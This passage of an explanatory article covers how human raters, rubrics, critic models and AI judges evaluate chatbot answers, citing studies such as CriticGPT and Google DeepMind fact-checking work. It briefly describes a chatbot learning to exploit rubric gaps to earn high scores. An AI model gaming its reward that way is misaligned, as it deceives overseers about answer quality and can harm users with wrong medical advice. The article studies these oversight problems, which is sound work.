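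In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, and a group of 45 more senior physicians used rubrics to grade the same answers. The sharpest disagreements were often about plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. Grading with a rubric still takes some of a specialist's judgment. For example, a grader may have to decide whether advice to go to hospital "if the bleeding is heavy" is specific enough to meet a criterion about when to go.

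A rubric's main weakness is that it covers only what its author thought of. Suppose a pharmacist writes criteria for the ibuprofen question that reward a warning about bleeding and penalise any claim that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban. An answer that gives the warning and then recommends naproxen would get full marks, although naproxen raises the risk of bleeding in much the same way. A pharmacist who read the answer would see the mistake immediately. A chatbot trained against the rubric for long enough may learn to exploit more such gaps, because answers that do so still get high scores.

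### Showing raters a critique

Instead of a fixed list, the company can give raters a critique written for each answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to list the problems in an answer to a programming question. To know what a good critique should find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the rankings, much as a company trains a chatbot.

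The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Half reported at least five years of Python experience, and they typically spent around 50 minutes on a critique. Although they could run the code and look things up, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

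McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reviewers writing fewer comments, and secondarily to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. So even an experienced programmer can lack the specialist knowledge needed to review a piece of code. The reviewers could decline tasks but declined only 4%, typically because a task was broken or not in English. Few seem to have declined because they didn't know a library, which fits the earlier evidence that people often don't notice the limits of their knowledge.

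CriticGPT's main failure was inventing bugs. Its critiques contained many more false or trivial complaints than people's did. After contractors edited them, the critiques caught about as many bugs and contained fewer of these complaints. A programmer can test whether a reported bug is real, but a generalist has no similar way to check an invented objection to Answer C about ibuprofen.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who had no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers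 in which it had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted complaints they couldn't check. But these factors can't easily explain the whole fourfold difference, which suggests that some bad answers had entered the training data with top ratings.

CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is several generations behind current models, so today's critic models can probably find more errors. The researchers didn't test whether a chatbot improves when its raters use a critic model. They warn that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent biases of its own.

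### Evidence or a verdict

How an AI assistant presents its work matters as much as the quality of that work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people through Prolific to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of runs that agree as its confidence.

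The automated fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual person and 80.6% for the majority of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people for those 280 and the fact-checker for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This reverses the usual direction of routing, since the machine passes its low-confidence sentences to people.

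The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. These are the results on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Raters right, when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
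| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. The assistant's verdict and reasoning helped most when they were correct but did harm when they were wrong, because raters over-relied on the assistant, following it even where they would have done better alone. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt.

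When the researchers settled the doubtful sentences by majority vote among raters who had quotations, total accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This left about 69 fewer mistakes in 1,918 than the fact-checker made alone. Some of the rise may come from practice, because the 89.3% used ratings from the first experiment, while people who had taken part in earlier experiments could join the later one with quotations.

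A third round of experiments makes this more likely. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining them with the fact-checker gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and raters did significantly worse when shown the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score than when given no help. So a company that tests its assistant on new raters can't assume the assistant will still help those raters a few months later.

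These sentences came from ordinary use of Gemini, not specifically from specialist prompts. A quotation from a drug leaflet would probably be enough for a generalist to reject Answer D. In the tooth example, a correct quotation about major surgery could still point the generalist to Answer B. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but Jain and colleagues asked them to avoid it and counted it as a mistake, so the study can't show whether assistance would help people skip when they should.

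AI assistance may well make raters skip less. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to label the themes in recorded community conversations, some of them about vaccine decisions. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Meta's Llama. These workers took an average of 66 to 91 seconds per quote on the main dataset, against 54 without help, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They reported more confidence, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the mix of labels changed significantly.

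Many of these quotes allow more than one reasonable label, so adopting a suggestion wasn't necessarily an error. The greater danger was in using the assisted labels to evaluate models. When the researchers treated those labels as the truth, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A company that helps its raters with one model and then evaluates a similar model on their ratings would partly be measuring how much the two models agree.

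Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant, which would cancel the benefit of involving people. Contractors who break their projects' rules by secretly asking a chatbot which answer is better put themselves in this position. They get a verdict with an explanation, the kind of help that led to over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

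### AI judges instead of raters

If raters mostly repeat the model's verdict, a company may not need them. The case for replacing crowd workers with models is now strong on some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. For each study, 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three trained coders followed the same written instructions to decide whether a text fitted a category. Recent models agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the trained coders substantially less often.

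The texts that models disagreed on also tended to be the ones people disagreed on, and clearer instructions raised agreement within both groups. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unclear texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, and that a model's label isn't wrong just because it differs from a person's. They suggest sending people the texts on which several models disagree.

The three coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students trained in political science but not experts on all 14 topics. They wrote most of the instructions with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited the models. The main findings held when they used three studies' original instructions instead. More important for chatbot ratings, the instructions and the text contained nearly everything a coder needed, as in the German study of hostile comments, whereas a rater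 would need more than that to judge an answer to the question about apixaban and the tooth.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, show why a medical subject doesn't always make a task specialist. Professional annotators working from detailed guidelines reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 when picking out medical terms, but 0.39 when judging whether a text raised a privacy issue about a disease. A system of several cooperating models came within about 0.02 of the annotators' kappa on average across seven tasks. But the two medical tasks can be done largely from the guidelines, without knowing which treatment is right.

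Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy makes a more direct comparison with specialists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the communications experts, slightly above the 0.58 among the experts themselves and well above the crowd's result. The 0.60 compares the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one person's, so the model isn't necessarily better than an expert. It also had worked examples in its prompt. The model tended to agree less with the experts where they often disagreed with one another, such as on whether a reply interpreted someone's feelings well.

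In the health studies, the AI judges' results depended on specialists. GPT-4.1 and the judges in *MedRealMM* and *ClinConsensus* all used expert criteria written for each case, so their agreement with physicians shows that they can apply such criteria, but not that they could have written them. Without expert criteria, the AI judges in the Karya evaluation of health chatbots tended to miss subtle errors.

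An AI judge may also share mistakes with the chatbot it rates. If both learned from the same websites that ibuprofen is safe with apixaban, the judge will approve Answer D, and asking it 50 times will produce the same confident verdict. A company can test for this with gold questions from a pharmacist, as it would with a human rater.

### When the chatbot beats the available specialists

All these methods are meant to match a specialist, which helps only while the specialist knows more than the chatbot. On some tasks, specialists no longer do. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, scores 96.3% on GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset, according to Artificial Analysis. The same page lists the experts' score on those questions as 65%, but LabIndex, a site that collects benchmark results, lists their Diamond score as 81.3%, so the 65% probably describes a larger set. The model's score is about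 15 points above even the higher figure.

The lead may be smaller than it looks. LabIndex also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, GPT-6 Astra gave the expected answer to at least half of the invalid ones, which could mean it had seen some of the answers in training. The questions have been available since 2023.

Multiple-choice questions don't need raters because they have an answer key. Rating becomes difficult when there is no key and the chatbot is this good. Suppose the chatbot is right 96.3% of the time and a specialist judges its answers correctly 81.3% of the time, with independent errors. The figures below show what happens when specialists reject an answer.

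| Specialists who all reject the answer | Chance that the answer is really wrong |
|---|---|
| One | 14% |
| Two | 42% |
| Three | 76% |

Six out of seven rejections by a single specialist would be mistakes, and training on them would make the chatbot worse. Adding a second specialist wouldn't reverse this. Using three specialists would, but only if they didn't share the same mistaken belief.

A model that is better than people on average can still be worse on particular items. People rated sentences better than Jain and colleagues' fact-checker did when it was unsure, and its confidence could be used to find those sentences. Specialists could likewise rate the items a chatbot is unsure about, even if it outperforms them overall, provided its confidence is equally well calibrated on specialist prompts.

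In the evidence from 2026, chatbots lead specialists most clearly on science questions with one correct answer, but they don't lead everywhere. GPT-5.5's lead in searching was over people without special training. In *MedRealMM*, which uses real online consultations from China, physicians had ample time and free access to reference material on 200 cases, and they scored higher than the strongest model on the same rubrics. They also scored higher than the answers from the original consultations. A company that finds its chatbot outperforming its physicians should therefore check whether it gave them enough time.
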